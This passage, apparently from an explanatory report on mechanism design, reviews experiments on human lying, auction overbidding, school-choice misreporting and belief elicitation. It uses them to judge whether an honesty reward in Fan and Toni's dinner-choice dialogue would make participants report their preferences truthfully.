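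The neutral labels give some reason to expect this. Typing "Option B" misled the employer as much as typing "I am an expert", but it was not a false statement, and most beginners were willing to do it. Silence about a preferred dinner may feel similarly harmless. A designer could try to change that by requiring each spouse to type "There is no dinner I would like better" before a claim is accepted, so that hiding an objection would require an explicit lie.

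People also differ in how much they dislike lying. Suppose the couple discuss meat and red wine, which is worth 1 to the wife, and her reward for honesty is 0.6. She gains 0.4 by hiding her objection, so she will be honest if her aversion to lying is 0.5 but not if it is 0. Even with explicit labels, about a third of the beginners' choices were lies. To make honesty dominant for everyone, a designer would have to set the reward at the full v2, as if nobody minded lying. A designer who could tolerate some lies could set it lower.

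### When listeners believe the lie

The gain from a lie often depends on whether the listener believes it. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005), in *Why Lying Pays*, studied a game in which a sender is equally likely to be type A or type B and tells a receiver "I am type A" or "I am type B". The receiver then chooses an action suited to type A, an action suited to type B, or a safe action that does fairly well in both cases. Type A senders want the receiver to identify them correctly. Type B senders get 4 points if the receiver plays safe, 3 if the receiver takes them for type A, and 2 if the receiver identifies them correctly.

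Two groups of 13 people in Japan played the game 156 times in total, changing partners and roles. Type B senders lied 54 out of 78 times. Receivers who heard "I am type A" acted on it about a third of the time and played safe 55 per cent of the time. Those who heard "I am type B" acted on it about half the time. These figures show less trust than Kawagoe and Takizawa describe when they conclude that receivers mostly believed what they heard.

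Receivers still trusted the messages enough that a type B sender would do better by lying. Based on the receivers' choices, such a sender would get an average of 3.4 points by lying and 2.8 by being honest. If receivers had ignored the messages and always played safe, the sender would have got 4 points whether they lied or not.

An extra payment of about 0.6 points for honesty would therefore have offset the average gain from lying. Making honesty dominant would take 2 points, because a receiver might believe "I am type B" but play safe after "I am type A". A designer who knows how receivers usually behave may therefore need much less than 2 points, but the smaller reward would fail if receivers behaved differently.

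Trusting listeners may also ask fewer questions, which makes lies harder to catch and raises the required reward. This doesn't apply to fabricated objections in Fan and Toni's dialogue, which defeat a claim whether or not the other agent believes them.

### Lying when honesty is dominant

People often overbid in second-price auctions, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (Ke, Kubitz and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which average bids were 15 to 35 per cent above the item's value to the bidder, depending on the rules for entering the auction.

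Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, tested whether bidders respond to the cost of this mistake. Each of 150 students took part in up to 60 auctions, with item values between 0 and 100. The researchers multiplied any losses by 0.1, 1 or 20 and told the bidders when the multiplier changed. Honest bidders never lose money, so honesty was dominant at every multiplier. The table shows the range of average overbids across four versions of the experiment.

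| Losses multiplied by | Average bid minus value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 to 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

The bidders seem to have weighed a better chance of winning against a possible loss. If they had worked out that honesty was dominant, they would have ignored the multiplier. When the multiplier was 0.1 or 1, only 5.8 per cent of auctions ended in a loss, and the median loss was 10 cents. Georganas and colleagues found that overbidding dropped as soon as the multiplier rose to 20, and that earlier losses did not explain the drop.

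Ties may partly explain why parents misreport their preferences in school admissions. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, had groups of 18 people compete for 18 places at seven imaginary schools. Each participant would receive £55 for a place at their best school, £40 for the second, and so on down to £2. One of the three admission rules tested, deferred acceptance, makes an honest ranking a dominant strategy. Only 26 per cent of the 108 parents under this rule ranked the schools honestly, compared with 29 and 23 per cent under the other two rules, which do not make honesty dominant.

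Most participants understood the instructions, since 88 per cent passed the comprehension quizzes. But under deferred acceptance, most false rankings got the parent the same school as the true one would have. The test of honesty was also strict, because a parent had to put all seven schools in the right order, whereas the wife in the dinner party only has to decide whether to object.

Some dominant strategies are also easier to recognize than others. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The dominant strategy is to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to the bidder, and Georganas and colleagues note that people learn to do this almost immediately. At each price, they only have to decide whether to stay in. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment in which people bid more honestly in a second-price auction when the researchers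 made clear that it was equivalent to an ascending auction.

The honesty reward may have a similar advantage. If W is between v2 and v1, an agent's worst payoff from honesty is at least as high as its best payoff from lying. The wife can see this without considering what her husband will do in each case. The second-price auction lacks this property, because an honest bid may win nothing while a higher bid may win the item cheaply.

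### Explaining the incentives

Telling people that honesty is best can make more of them truthful. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2020, *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*) tested this in second-price-style auctions for several items at once. About 20 per cent of participants were truthful without advice, compared with 47 per cent with it.

But showing people exactly how the payments work can make them less honest, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told participants the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. A participant who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Reporting the true chance is the only way to maximize the overall probability of winning.

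All participants were told that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw the exact odds, 41.5 per cent of reports were false, compared with 21.7 per cent among those who did not. Only 15 per cent of those who saw the odds were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

Participants who saw the odds could see how little a lie would cost. If the true chance of red is 80 per cent, an honest report wins 84 per cent of the time and a report of 70 per cent wins 83 per cent of the time, a difference worth 8 cents on average. The false report also looks like cheap insurance, because it raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if the urn is red. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review other experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods of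 asking people for their beliefs also discourage honesty.

### What this means for the honesty reward

None of these experiments tested Fan and Toni's reward, so we can only infer its effect on real people from other games. The experiments with small losses suggest that a reward just above v2 would not be enough. At a reward of 1.01, for instance, the wife would lose only 0.01 by hiding her objection to meat and red wine, and she might well ignore that loss.

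The reward can't make honesty worth much more than lying if an agent's two best outcomes have similar values. Even at the midpoint between v2 and v1, the cheapest lie costs an agent only

(v1 − v2)/2.

If the wife valued her two favourite dinners at $20 and $19.80, a lie would cost her only 10 cents under the best possible reward. She might then lie often, and each lie could still give the couple the wrong verdict.

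A direct test could have pairs of people play the dinner game with rewards of 1, 1.01 and 1.5. Half the pairs could accept a claim by staying silent, and the other half by typing that they preferred no other dinner. Comparing the two halves would show whether people hide their preferences less when hiding requires a false statement, and whether that requirement can replace part of the reward.
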